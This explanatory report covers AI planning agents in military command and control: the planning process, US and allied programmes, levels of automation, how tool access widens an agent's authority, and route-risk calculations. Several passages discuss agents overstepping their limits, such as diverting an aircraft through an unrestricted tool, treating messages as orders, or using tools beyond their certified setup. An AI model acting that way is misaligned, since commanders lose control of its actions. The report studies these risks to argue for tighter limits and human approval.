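# AI agents in military mission planning: their role, the points at which people must decide, and their connection to command-and-control systems

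## What is military mission planning, and what makes a planning system an agent?

Military mission planning turns a task into orders that units can carry out. A commander, the officer with legal authority over a force, plans with a staff of specialists in intelligence, movement, supply, communications and other fields. They work out what the task requires, develop several ways to do it, choose one and write the orders. Armed forces plan both supply runs and invasions this way.

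Software has long helped with parts of mission planning, such as drawing maps, measuring distances and storing reports. Large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can write and answer in ordinary language, have made a different kind of helper possible, the AI agent. An agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions and tools. Armed forces have started to buy agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) cite Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026, and write that other militaries are developing comparable systems or may soon do so.

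### From task to order

The US Army calls its planning procedure the military decision-making process. *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Army field manual, lists seven steps, and The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, a page on a more recent commercial guide for officers, lists the same seven.

1. **Receipt of mission.** A higher headquarters sends a task. The staff collects maps, earlier orders and current reports, and works out how much time it has.
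2. **Mission analysis.** The staff establishes what the task requires, which forces are available, and what it knows about the enemy, the ground and the weather. It also separates facts from assumptions.
3. **Course of action development.** A course of action is one candidate way of carrying out the mission. The staff sketches several that differ in more than detail.
4. **Course of action analysis.** The staff plays each candidate through in a war game, with somebody taking the enemy's side.
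5. **Comparison.** The staff sets the candidates against each other on criteria such as speed and risk.
6. **Approval.** The commander picks one, alters one, or sends the staff back to work.
7. **Orders production.** The staff writes up the chosen course as an order that assigns each unit its task.

During planning, the headquarters sends warning orders, short notices that let units start preparing before the plan is complete. The commercial guide has sixteen pages on mission analysis and two on approval, which may roughly indicate that analysis takes more time.

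The order of the steps matters because each one uses the output of the previous one. In the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on division planning in large-scale combat operations (LSCO), observers from the Army's Mission Command Training Program report that staffs in exercises often try to develop and analyse courses of action in a single meeting. They write that this does not work because a staff must develop a course of action before it can war-game it. They estimate that a properly manned planning cell needs about two days for the whole process. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, adds that the process depends on an involved commander and a practised staff, and that units that had trained in it beforehand did better at the Army's combat training centres.

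Other organisations plan in similar ways. An NDU Press article (2017) describes joint planning, which involves several US services, as a process that runs from initiation through mission analysis and course-of-action development to approval and a plan or order. NATO's *Allied Joint Publication (AJP)-5(B)* attaches risk-management steps to each planning stage.

Planning continues after the order is issued. The Army's definition of execution, reproduced in The Lightning Press' *The Operations Process*, covers adjusting an operation as well as carrying it out. The U.S. Army paper on divisions quotes a description of a plan or order as "an interim product". In a division at war, one staff cell controls the current fight, a second prepares the next and a third plans the one after that. The third cell plans a future phase day by day, the second refines that plan into blocks of a few hours, and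 units receive the changes in short fragmentary orders.

The paper's example is the US 9th Infantry Division in Normandy. Within about ten days in June 1944, it passed through another division's lines, crossed the Douve river, cut off the Cotentin peninsula, turned ninety degrees to the north and began its attack on Cherbourg. Under today's organisation, the second cell would have been finishing the orders for the river crossing while the first was still managing the passage of lines. A tool that produces one plan and stops covers only a small part of this work. *Beyond Linear Planning* (Liikola and Blomvall, 2025), written by two serving officers who argue for wider use of agents, therefore treats planning during execution as part of planning.

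### Command, control and the shared picture

Command and control (C2) is the authority, people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. According to Richard and colleagues, command sets the intent and the initial conditions, and control modifies conditions as the situation evolves. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. For example, command includes deciding that a bridge must be open by nightfall and how much danger to the engineers is acceptable. Control includes moving a company to the other bank because the river has risen.

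The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) puts more weight on who holds each role. It defines command as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment", and this authority belongs to a person, never to a headquarters. Commanders may delegate authority, but they stay responsible for what follows. Control, which the Army regards as more science than art, deals with measurable things such as movement rates, fuel and time. It helps the commander compare the actual situation with the desired one and decide whether to adjust the plan to bring them together. This depends on feedback from subordinate units, higher headquarters and neighbouring units.

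On this account, software could do much of the work of control, which is largely measuring, comparing and proposing adjustments. It could not command, because it holds no rank and bears no responsibility. Richard and colleagues use a definition that does not specify who performs either function, so an analyst can record that a machine has taken over a function before anyone has settled whether doctrine allows it.

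A concept of operations, in the glossary of the National Academies' *Appendix E*, is a general description of the actions a force will take to accomplish its mission. Systems engineers also use the term, and *Concept of Operations (ConOps) (glossary)* in SEBoK, their standard reference work, describes it as a statement "in broad outline" of an organisation's assumptions or intent about an operation or series of operations. For an agent, the document has to describe both how the mission will run and how the system will run within it, including who does what and who decides what.

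The common operating picture is the shared display of where people believe friendly, hostile and other objects to be. The National Academies glossary defines it as a single identical display across commands. The U.S. Army doctrine of 2019 requires only common data beneath displays that each user may tailor, so a supply officer and an air-defence officer can look at different maps of the same data. In both versions the picture records beliefs, and it may not show how certain each one is. The symbol for an enemy launcher glimpsed yesterday can look as solid as the symbol for a friendly truck that reports its own position every minute.

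### One flight, four kinds of software

An invented case illustrates the differences between planning tools. A forward unit with wounded soldiers is running short of blood and surgical supplies. Its brigade, the headquarters above it, has an uncrewed cargo aircraft at a supply base to the rear. A hostile air-defence site, a radar with missiles that can shoot the aircraft down, is somewhere between the base and the unit. Two reports place the site in different spots, and neither is recent. The blood spoils if it travels too long, so the delivery has a deadline. The aircraft is unarmed, and the brigade wants to get past the site without attacking it. In flight, the aircraft follows a route stored on board, which the brigade can replace as long as the radio link holds.

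A route calculator takes a starting point, a destination, the aircraft's range and the areas to avoid, and returns the path that best meets those conditions. An officer has to draw the area around an air-defence site by hand, and if the officer draws it in the wrong place, the program will still plan the route around it. When a new report arrives, somebody must redraw the area and run the calculation again.

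An image classifier does a narrower job. It has learned from labelled pictures to label new ones, so it can take a photograph of a clearing and return "radar vehicle" with a score. It has no information about the flight, the blood or the deadline.

If an officer pastes in both reports, a chatbot can write a readable summary of the threat or a first draft of the order, but it then waits for the next prompt. *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2024, distinguishes agentic systems from the language models then in popular use. Those models needed a separate prompt for each simple task, whereas an agentic system works through a series of tasks on its own towards a complex objective.

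An agent planning the same flight starts from the goal. It might retrieve both reports, detect that they conflict, search for a more recent photograph, run the classifier on it, pass the result to the route calculator, test the routes against the weather and draft a comparison for the staff. An agent can include all three of the other programs, and it may use the same language model as the chatbot. It differs from them in that it can choose the next step and carry it out.

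Richard and colleagues define agentic AI by four abilities, drawing on a 1995 definition by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. An agent operates without direct human intervention, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative towards an objective, and communicates with people and other systems. They exclude rule-based systems, classical machine learning and single-turn text generators. Liikola and Blomvall name nearly the same four abilities, and contrast agents with software that follows fixed rules. Richard and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, which seems right, since a chatbot that can search a database falls somewhere in the middle. A product's label is less informative than who chooses the next step and whether the system can act on that choice without a person intervening.

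### Inside the agent

The language model, the most familiar part of the system, receives and produces text. It relies on the parts around it to look things up or send anything to an aircraft. Richard and colleagues describe a generic arrangement of these parts, without claiming that any fielded military system matches it exactly. A person uses the operator interface to state the intent, see the results and override them. The system can call on tools such as databases, sensors, a route calculator and a connected command-and-control system. The orchestrator, a program that connects the model to everything else, breaks the task up, calls the tools and delegates work to other agents.

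For the cargo flight, the loop would run roughly like this. The orchestrator sends the model the goal, the limits, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a next step, such as a request for every recent report on the air-defence site. The orchestrator checks whether the limits allow that request, runs the query, adds the answer to the record and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a finished proposal, the system reaches a limit on time or steps, or the next step needs a person's approval. Because each answer shapes the next request, two runs from the same starting point can end in different plans, which is one reason these systems are hard to test.

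An agent's memory includes the working record of the current session, whatever the system keeps between sessions, and the document collections it retrieves from. An officer who comes on shift at midnight can therefore inherit everything the agent gathered for the previous shift, including any mistakes.

The orchestrator can also hand parts of a task to subagents. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a planning system uses one subagent to model supply needs, another to model strike options and a third to model intelligence collection, and the orchestrator merges their results. The cargo flight might need one subagent for weather and one for the air-defence site.

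Some of this work carries authority, though much of it looks clerical. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent that selects its own sources gains a share in the decision, because its selection determines what information the commander can reason with. If the agent queries only the radar-signal database and never retrieves the newer photograph, the commander will choose among routes based on a selection that no officer made.

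### Who does what, and who approves

The table shows one sensible way of dividing the work on the cargo flight. A real brigade might draw the lines elsewhere.

| Step | Staff | Agent | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the mission | Alerts the supply base; sets the agent's limits | Loads the task, the limits and the list of tools | States the intent: blood delivered before the deadline, aircraft intact if possible |
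| Analysing it | Checks airspace rules and the real deadline with the forward unit | Retrieves weather, terrain and threat reports; flags the conflict over the site | Says how much risk to the aircraft is acceptable |
| Developing options | Adds options from outside the agent's tools, such as a road convoy | Proposes several routes | Gives guidance if the options look too alike |
| Analysing them | Plays the enemy in a war game | Tests each route against both reported positions | Attends if time allows |
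| Comparing them | Challenges the assumptions and recommends one | Sets out time, fuel and exposure for each route | Questions the recommendation |
| Approving one | Briefs the commander | Waits | Chooses, alters or rejects |
| Issuing orders | Checks the order and sends it | Drafts the order and the route file | Authorises the flight |
| Revising in flight | Watches the flight and the incoming reports | Compares new reports with the plan; works out detours | Decides on changes beyond the agreed limits |

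Systems in the last rows can have a human in the loop, who must approve before the system acts, or a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can stop it.

Suppose that halfway through the flight a new report puts the air-defence site close to the route. If a human is in the loop, the agent proposes a detour, and the aircraft keeps flying towards the danger until someone approves the detour. If a human is on the loop, the agent sends the detour at once and an operator can cancel it. This is faster, but it relies on the operator noticing a bad detour soon enough to stop it and on a working radio link.

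Both phrases apply to particular actions, though loose usage often hides this. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, a scholar and Army reserve officer expects agents to fuse intelligence and even automate "limited decision cycles", with a human still in the loop. That leaves open which of those cycles would wait for approval. An agent can run dozens of queries that nobody reviews and still have a human in the loop for launching the aircraft. The brigade has to decide for each action whether approval is needed. A weather query needs nobody's approval and the launch needs the commander's, but people will argue about the detour.

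## What work are armed forces giving to planning agents, and how is that role scoped?

Armed forces have announced agents for jobs from drafting campaign plans, which can take a headquarters months, to showing a commander options within seconds. Most of the announced programmes are American. Someone has to decide what the agent may do without approval in each job, but officials have published far more about speed than about these limits. Some of the public statements about human control come from company executives, so the source of each statement matters.

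### Drafting plans at headquarters

Thunderforge comes closest to ordinary staff work. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, hired Scale AI to build the prototype. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the first users would be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which each direct US forces across a region. Scale supplies the agents, Microsoft a language model, and the defence company Anduril its Lattice software, which shares data between systems.

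In its solicitation, DIU asked for software that could summarise planning documents, draft operations plans and orders, war-game candidate courses of action, and compare their risks. These tasks cover most of the seven planning steps, but not approval. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, such software is appealing because staff officers spend hundreds of hours pulling together data from incompatible, ageing computer systems. DIU expected the two commands to start with campaign development, the allocation of resources across a theatre, and strategic assessment, all much larger jobs than planning a single cargo flight.

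It is unclear how far Thunderforge has moved beyond the prototype. In January, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, by two Scale executives (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), described agents running thousands of simulations overnight as a future capability. By October, *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, was relaying a Breaking Defense item reporting that the technology was deployed at both commands. But that item also presents a new Scale eBook for senior officers, so it is weak evidence that planners rely on the system day to day.

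US Space Command tried a more modest use of AI at a four-day meeting in November 2025, where more than 70 leaders worked on the command's campaign order for 2026 (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*). Four teams used three AI tools and switched tools on the second day to compare results. They spent much of their time on ways of prompting, which suggests the tools were more like chatbots than agents. Staff chose the doctrine and reference documents beforehand, a task an agent would do itself, and checked the output afterwards.

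The announced work most similar to the resupply flight is at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technologists working next to the command's operators built dozens of prototype apps during the Iran war, including some AI bots.

### Agent Network and Maven

The Department of War (2026) launched seven "pace-setting" projects in a memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. One of them, Agent Network, would develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, so the project covers both the planning of an operation and the attacks within it.

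The Secretary of War also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people want from it. He told officials to get the latest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release. If the model inside an agent changes every few months, a limit that depends on the model's habits may not hold after the next update. Limits on the agent's role therefore have to be built into the software around the model and the list of tools it can reach.

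Agent Network itself followed in June. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with Pacific, Southern and European Commands, building on work by the software company Palantir and by Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. MeriTalk reports that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that units would draw agents from a common network instead of each building their own. The department promised testing "throughout development and fielding", which suggests that the June launch began a development effort rather than delivering a finished product.

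Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* includes a counterargument to these expectations from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, a small unit of text. Sikka argues that when a task needs more computation than that, the model cannot reliably avoid making things up. His argument is strongest when the model does the work itself. It applies less to an agent that passes a route search to a route calculator, although the model still has to pose the right problem and judge the answer.

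The same article quotes a defence intelligence security official from outside the project who was enthusiastic about agents but expected governing them all to be nearly impossible. That worry is plausible, since Williams reports in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* that Pentagon staff had already built more than 100,000 agents, mostly for routine work on unclassified networks.

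Palantir's Maven Smart System is already in use. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes it as a platform that analyses and fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. It reportedly had a larger role in the Iran war. DeCamp (2026), in *US Army Building “Autonomous Kill Webs” On Russia’s Doorstep*, cites an analysis in the defence publication War on the Rocks, which states that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is a second-hand account on a site critical of US military action, and it leaves unclear how closely people examined each target. If it is right, the software had gone from detecting objects to ranking targets.

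### One instruction for many vehicles

The Defense Innovation Unit's (DIU) prize challenge covers the step after planning, when somebody has to tell the vehicles what to do. An uncrewed vehicle generally needs at least one trained operator to direct it constantly by remote control, except in the most basic tasks (Breaking Defense, 2026). *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026) announces up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for many vehicles at once. DIU's partners are the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon body. The orchestrator coordinates vehicles in the way that an orchestrator inside an agent coordinates tools and subagents.

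Companies work through a series of sprints, and those that fail one drop out. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that SpaceX and xAI are among the entrants and that true swarming remains largely unproven in combat.

Plain language would suit the cargo flight well. An officer could say "get the blood there before the deadline and stay clear of the air-defence site", and the software would then have to turn "clear" into a distance in kilometres. If the officer never sees that distance, the software has set how much risk the aircraft runs.

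The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may end up running many of the vehicles that planning agents task. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would bring the services' separate drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026, and a memorandum two months later aimed for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memorandum, the secretary could delegate existing authorities if legislation did not come. The memorandum defines the command's mission around building and sustaining cheap uncrewed forces, which leaves the planning software to other organisations.

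### Work outside the United States

NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in 2025 for the headquarters that runs its operations. DeCamp quotes Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of US Army Europe and Africa, who in December 2026 described a single data-sharing network along NATO's eastern flank in which each nation would keep ownership and control of its own data. Norrie said the Army is building the network and will rehearse it in its 2027 exercises.

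Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) warns that China is racing to build "command brains" that would shorten the time US commanders have to decide. Chinese forces may well be doing so, but Scale sells the product it recommends in response, so its warning is not independent evidence of what China has fielded.

The most explicit public scheme for limiting an agent comes from Brazil, though it is so far only a proposal. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), all but one of them affiliated with an aeronautics institute, describe a coordinating agent that splits a request among specialised agents, each with access only to the data and tools its role requires. To recommend a resupply route, for example, an agent would query maps, weather forecasts and reports of dangerous areas, then propose alternatives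 with the advantages and risks of each. A person would have to approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it took effect.

Braga and colleagues also vary the agent's freedom by type of work. In administrative work it may query and consolidate non-sensitive data fairly freely, but it produces only reports. In strategic work it produces analyses for generals and the defence ministry. At the level of a theatre of operations it may propose courses of action, which the commander must approve. In tactical work it may see live sensor data but may only raise alerts and make suggestions. The cargo flight does not fit neatly into these categories, because to plan one route the agent needs both blood stocks, which are logistics data and therefore classed as administrative, and the position of the air-defence site, which is tactical.

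### What officials and vendors promise about people

| Programme | Status | Stated human role | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Prototype; reported in use at two commands | "Always under human oversight" | Scale AI, the vendor, in Breaking Defense |
| Thunderforge | As above | Faster planning that maintains "human judgment" | DIU's solicitation, in DefenseScoop |
| Agent Network | Launched June 2026, still in development | Commanders stay in charge of every decision; no autonomous selection or striking of targets | Department of War |
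| Vehicle orchestrator | Prize contest | The human always understands what the system is doing and why | The DAWG's director, a Marine general, in a Defense Innovation Unit release |
| Maven Smart System | In use | None in the one-line description | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office |
| Brazilian architecture | Proposal | Approval before any operational effect | Braga and colleagues |

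Of these, only the Brazilian wording specifies a point in the process where the system must wait. "Oversight" could mean that a person watches and rarely intervenes. The Agent Network wording is firmer, but it covers only the final choice, which the commander makes from a list the agents have drawn up.

In 2025, Scale AI promised that people would always oversee Thunderforge's tools. In its January 2026 paper, however, it argues for moving commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and adds that systems cut off by jamming may need to operate with full autonomy for extended periods. It is hard to see how people could oversee a system they cannot reach. Scale also uses "on the loop" when a system presents higher-level courses of action for a commander to decide on. In the ordinary sense of the terms, that commander is still in the loop for the plan, and at most on the loop for the smaller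 actions within it.

A vendor's assurance can also appear on an official page. *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026), published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, quotes a retired general who is now a senior vice president at Anduril as saying that AI "is not designed to replace the commander". On the same panel, Major General John Cogbill, a serving commander, said that AI cannot replace command responsibility or the acceptance of risk. A company can say what its product is designed to do, but Cogbill was talking about who is responsible for the result.

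### Four functions and ten levels

Human-factors researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided what a machine can take over from a person into four functions, which Richard and colleagues list as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. For each function a designer chooses how much to automate. They illustrated the range with a ten-level scale:

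1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
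10. It decides and acts on its own, and ignores the person.

A human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and a human on the loop to roughly levels 6 and 7, provided the person can still stop or reverse the action at level 7. The levels apply to each function separately, so on the cargo flight the agent might gather weather data without asking anyone, narrow the routes to a few (level 3), and send nothing to the aircraft without approval (level 5).

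The same breakdown helps compare the programmes. According to the department, Agent Network heavily automates acquisition and analysis, prepares the selection, and leaves the action to people. Maven's official description covers only acquisition and analysis, but its reported use in Iran extends to selection.

The scale fits an autopilot's altitude control better than it fits an agent. The altitude control's function stays the same, so a designer can assign it one level. An agent may move from reading a report to requesting a photograph within the same task, so the designer has to assign a level to each kind of step it could take.

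### Advise, recommend, orchestrate

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a short paper on doctrine, proposes fewer categories. Doctrine would replace general talk of people in or on the loop with three authority models, "advise, recommend, orchestrate", and vary them by function, echelon (the level of headquarters) and consequence. The paper does not define the three models, but on a plain reading, an agent that advises supplies information and analysis, one that recommends proposes a particular action and waits for a decision, and one that orchestrates carries out steps itself within set limits.

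Scale also argues that planning, sensor fusion, logistics and battle management can take more machine support sooner than lethal or politically sensitive functions. Scale sells Thunderforge, a planning product, so it has an interest in planning being among the early uses. But the idea of treating functions differently doesn't rest on Scale alone, since Braga and colleagues also vary authority by kind of work.

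An agent's function is an unreliable guide to the danger involved. Even a logistics flight can lose an aircraft and leave wounded soldiers without blood. The time available for approval also matters, as does reversibility, because a bad draft wastes a few minutes while a bad launch may lose the aircraft.

US Army Cyber Command already reviews, task by task, whether its AI agents still need a human check, though for network operations and not for mission planning. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says that staff watch the agents work, retrain them where necessary and gradually give them more freedom. In October 2026, all of the agents' work still had a human in the loop.

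### Scoping the resupply flight

The table applies the three authority models to the cargo flight. The entries are one brigade's plausible choices.

| Task | Consequence of an error | Reversibility | Time available | Permitted authority | Permitted tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch weather and terrain data | Low: staff would probably notice an odd route | Full: run the query again | Minutes | Orchestrate | Read-only weather and map databases |
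| Choose and fetch threat reports | High: a missed report hides the site's real position | Full before launch, little afterwards | Up to an hour | Orchestrate, and list every source searched | Read-only access to a fixed list of report databases |
| Request a new photograph | Moderate: another unit loses the use of a camera | Partial: that unit cannot recover the time | Up to an hour | Recommend; an intelligence officer approves | A form that drafts the request |
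| Compare routes | High: the commander reasons from the comparison | Full until launch | Up to an hour | Advise | Route calculator |
| Write the route file | High: a wrong waypoint could lead into missile range | Full until somebody loads the file | Minutes | Recommend | A drafts folder with no link to the aircraft |
| Launch | High: aircraft and blood at risk | Partial: recall works while the link holds | Minutes | None; the commander orders it | None |
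| Divert within corridors that the commander approved | Moderate: delay and extra fuel | Partial: depends on link and fuel | Perhaps a minute | Orchestrate; the operator can cancel | An upload tool that rejects any route outside those corridors |
| Divert elsewhere or turn back | High: the blood may spoil or never arrive | Partial | Minutes | Recommend | Draft detours only |
| Move the site's symbol on the shared picture | High: other units plan around it | Partial: they may act before a correction | Minutes | Recommend | Draft entries, with no write access |

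The brigade asks for a record of the agent's search because requiring approval for every query about the threat would make the agent pointless. An officer can check that record for databases the agent should have searched but didn't. Even moving a symbol on the map can affect other headquarters, which will treat the new position as information and may route their own aircraft by it.

The brigade lets the agent divert the aircraft on its own when a short delay could be fatal and the commander has already accepted the possible corridors. Outside those corridors, the brigade accepts a slower answer. The concept of operations sets how wide the corridors are.

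### Why access to a tool grants authority

Richard and colleagues illustrate the last column with an invented case in which a system manages unit allocation across a theatre. It proposes transferring a maintenance unit between support areas and reassigning the unit that screens, or guards, the main effort (the force on which the commander has staked the operation). The second move would come an hour before that force goes into action, leaving it without a screen when it is most vulnerable.

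The software classes both moves as the same kind of action because each reassigns a unit. A tester who sorts actions by type would put them in one class and try one example, which might well be the maintenance unit. The tester can list the units and data feeds, but not every reallocation the system could build from them. Richard and colleagues conclude that the system exercises whatever authority its tools enable, whether or not a commander has explicitly granted it. They ran no experiment, and the case supports the narrower point that permission for one type of action can cover actions that differ greatly in seriousness.

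The same problem can arise with the cargo flight. The brigade's written instructions might allow the agent only to recommend detours, while its software includes a general tool for sending route files to the aircraft. The agent could then divert the aircraft, turn it back or send it somewhere new, and the only safeguard would be an instruction that the model may misread or fail to follow. If the agent can write drafts but has no tool to transmit them, it cannot divert the aircraft that way, even if it reasons badly.

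Giving an agent narrow tools does not fully limit its authority, because people act on what it sends them. An agent with permission to message the supply base might write that the flight has moved forward by an hour. If the loading crew treats the message as an order, the agent has gained authority over the departure time. The brigade would need to tell the crew whose messages count as orders, or have the software mark the agent's messages as information only.

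An agent's permissions can also grow after the brigade has agreed them. According to Richard and colleagues, agentic systems in service can come to use platforms, databases and tools beyond their certified configuration. A technician who connects the agent to the brigade's fuel system so that it can check stocks may also let it reserve fuel. The agent could then reserve fuel for a flight nobody has approved, taking it from one the commander has approved. Each new connection therefore needs its own row in the table before anyone switches it on.

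## How would an agent plan a route?

On the cargo flight, the agent would leave most of the route work to the route calculator, one of the tools the brigade lets it call. The calculator treats the map as a set of points joined by segments, gives each segment a score, and looks for the chain of segments from the supply base to the forward unit with the lowest total score. The agent has to set up the calculation by deciding which areas to close, how dangerous each stretch is and how much delay is worth accepting to avoid danger.

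### Costs and hard limits

Route planners often lay a grid over the map. *APULSE* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) covers route planning for an uncrewed ground vehicle in hostile territory, with the risk in each grid cell calculated beforehand from known enemy positions, sensor ranges and terrain cover. The time a segment takes is its length divided by the vehicle's speed. An aircraft's fuel use depends on time, height and wind.

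Hard limits differ from costs because a route that breaks a hard limit can't make up for it with savings elsewhere. If a segment crosses closed airspace, the calculator removes it from the map. No single segment breaks a fuel reserve, so the calculator has to keep a running total of fuel used on each partial route and drop the route once the aircraft could no longer land with its reserve. It checks the blood's deadline the same way.

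Software can blur the difference between a limit and a high penalty. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) assigns each map cell the probability that an uncrewed aircraft will fail while crossing it, and its search avoids dangerous cells unless there is no other way through. That may be sensible for risky airspace, but airspace the aircraft must never enter has to be a limit.

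### Turning risk into minutes

An agent can add up the minutes on each leg of a route, but it has to multiply the chances of surviving each leg. An aircraft with a 5% chance of loss on each of two legs survives both with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Soares and Grilo turn this multiplication into addition by giving each leg a risk cost of −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance of loss on that leg and ln is the natural logarithm. The route with the smallest total risk cost has the best chance of survival.

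To set that total against time, the brigade can multiply it by a weight, w, measured in minutes:

cost = minutes + w × (−ln(1 − p))

Suppose the calculator finds two routes. Route A follows a valley near one of the suspected missile positions and takes 30 minutes, with a 10% chance of losing the aircraft. Route B detours past a lake and takes 42 minutes, with a 2% chance. The logarithm turns these chances into 0.105 and 0.020.

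| Weight w | Cost of route A | Cost of route B | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35.3 | 43.0 | A |
| 100 | 40.5 | 44.0 | A |
| 141 | 44.9 | 44.8 | Practically a tie |
| 200 | 51.1 | 46.0 | B |
| 400 | 72.1 | 50.1 | B |

The routes tie when w is about 141, which is the 12 extra minutes divided by the 0.085 difference in risk cost. At that weight, one percentage point of risk counts as much as roughly 1.4 minutes.

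The mathematics doesn't determine whether w should be 141, 50 or 400. Whoever sets w decides how much danger to accept for the aircraft in order to get blood to the wounded sooner. The commander should make that judgement, but an instruction such as "aircraft intact if possible" doesn't specify a value for w, and an agent could fill one in by itself.

The agent can show how the choice of weight affects the route by reporting the weight at which the best route changes. *An ArcGIS Framework for Mapping Human-Centered Noise Annoyance for AAM Infrastructure Planning* (2026) similarly compares civil air taxi routes under seven different weightings of distance, noise annoyance and an airspace penalty. For the cargo flight, the staff could tell the commander that route A is better when the weight is below 141 and route B is better when it is above. They should also say how much this threshold depends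 on p. If route A's real risk is 5%, the threshold rises to about 386, so a poor estimate of the danger can matter as much as the choice of weight.

Instead of using the weight w, Soares and Grilo minimise risk within a fixed time limit. If the blood has to arrive within 40 minutes, only route A qualifies, but if it has 45 minutes, the calculator picks route B. A deadline is easier for a commander to discuss than a weight. But this method will use all the available time to achieve even a tiny gain in safety.

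Both methods multiply survival chances as if the danger on each segment were independent, which is doubtful when the missile site's location is uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that the site covers two cells on a route. If it does, each cell carries a 50% chance of loss, and if it doesn't, both are safe. Averaging gives each cell a 25% chance of loss, and multiplying the survival chances along the route gives a 44% chance of loss, but the true figure is 37.5%. The agent should calculate the risk of the whole route for each possible site position, then average the results.

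### How A* finds the cheapest path

A brigade's area contains too many possible routes to evaluate them all. The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star") skips most of them by giving each partial route a score, f = g + h, and always extending the one with the lowest score. *One-Shot Strategically Deconflicted Route and Operational Volume Generation for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) defines g as the distance covered so far and h as an estimate of the distance remaining, commonly the straight-line distance to the goal. For the cargo flight, g and h would both be measured in the cost formula's minutes.

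Suppose w = 100 and the aircraft can safely reach the mouth of the valley in 12 minutes or the lake in 20. A straight flight to the unit would take 17 minutes from the valley mouth and 21 from the lake, so the scores are 29 for the valley and 41 for the lake.

1. The program extends the valley route, which has the lower score. The remaining leg really takes 18 minutes and carries the 10% risk, so the finished route costs 40.5.
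2. It compares 40.5 with the lake's score of 41. Even a straight, perfectly safe flight from the lake could not beat the valley route, so the program stops without ever costing the leg beyond the lake.

With w = 200, the finished valley route has a cost of 51.1, so the unfinished lake route, at 41, is now worth extending. The program extends it, finds that its full cost is 46.0 and returns route B.

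The result is guaranteed to be the lowest-cost route only if h never exceeds the true remaining cost. Straight-line time at top speed normally meets this condition, because no route is shorter and risk never lowers the cost. But a tailwind could carry the aircraft faster than the estimate assumes, and the program might then discard the best route.

A time budget makes the search harder. Two partial routes can reach the same point, one sooner and the other more safely, and the program must keep both because the safer one may turn out to be too slow for the budget. On a large grid, these pairs multiply until the program runs out of time or memory. Soares and Grilo group arrivals into short time intervals and keep only the safest in each, which gives up a little accuracy. In their tests on large terrain maps, the method solved every problem, including some on which competing methods failed or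 took too long. An answer within seconds lets an officer ask how much safer the route becomes with ten more minutes, and makes replanning in flight practical.

### Language model as planner, or language model plus solver

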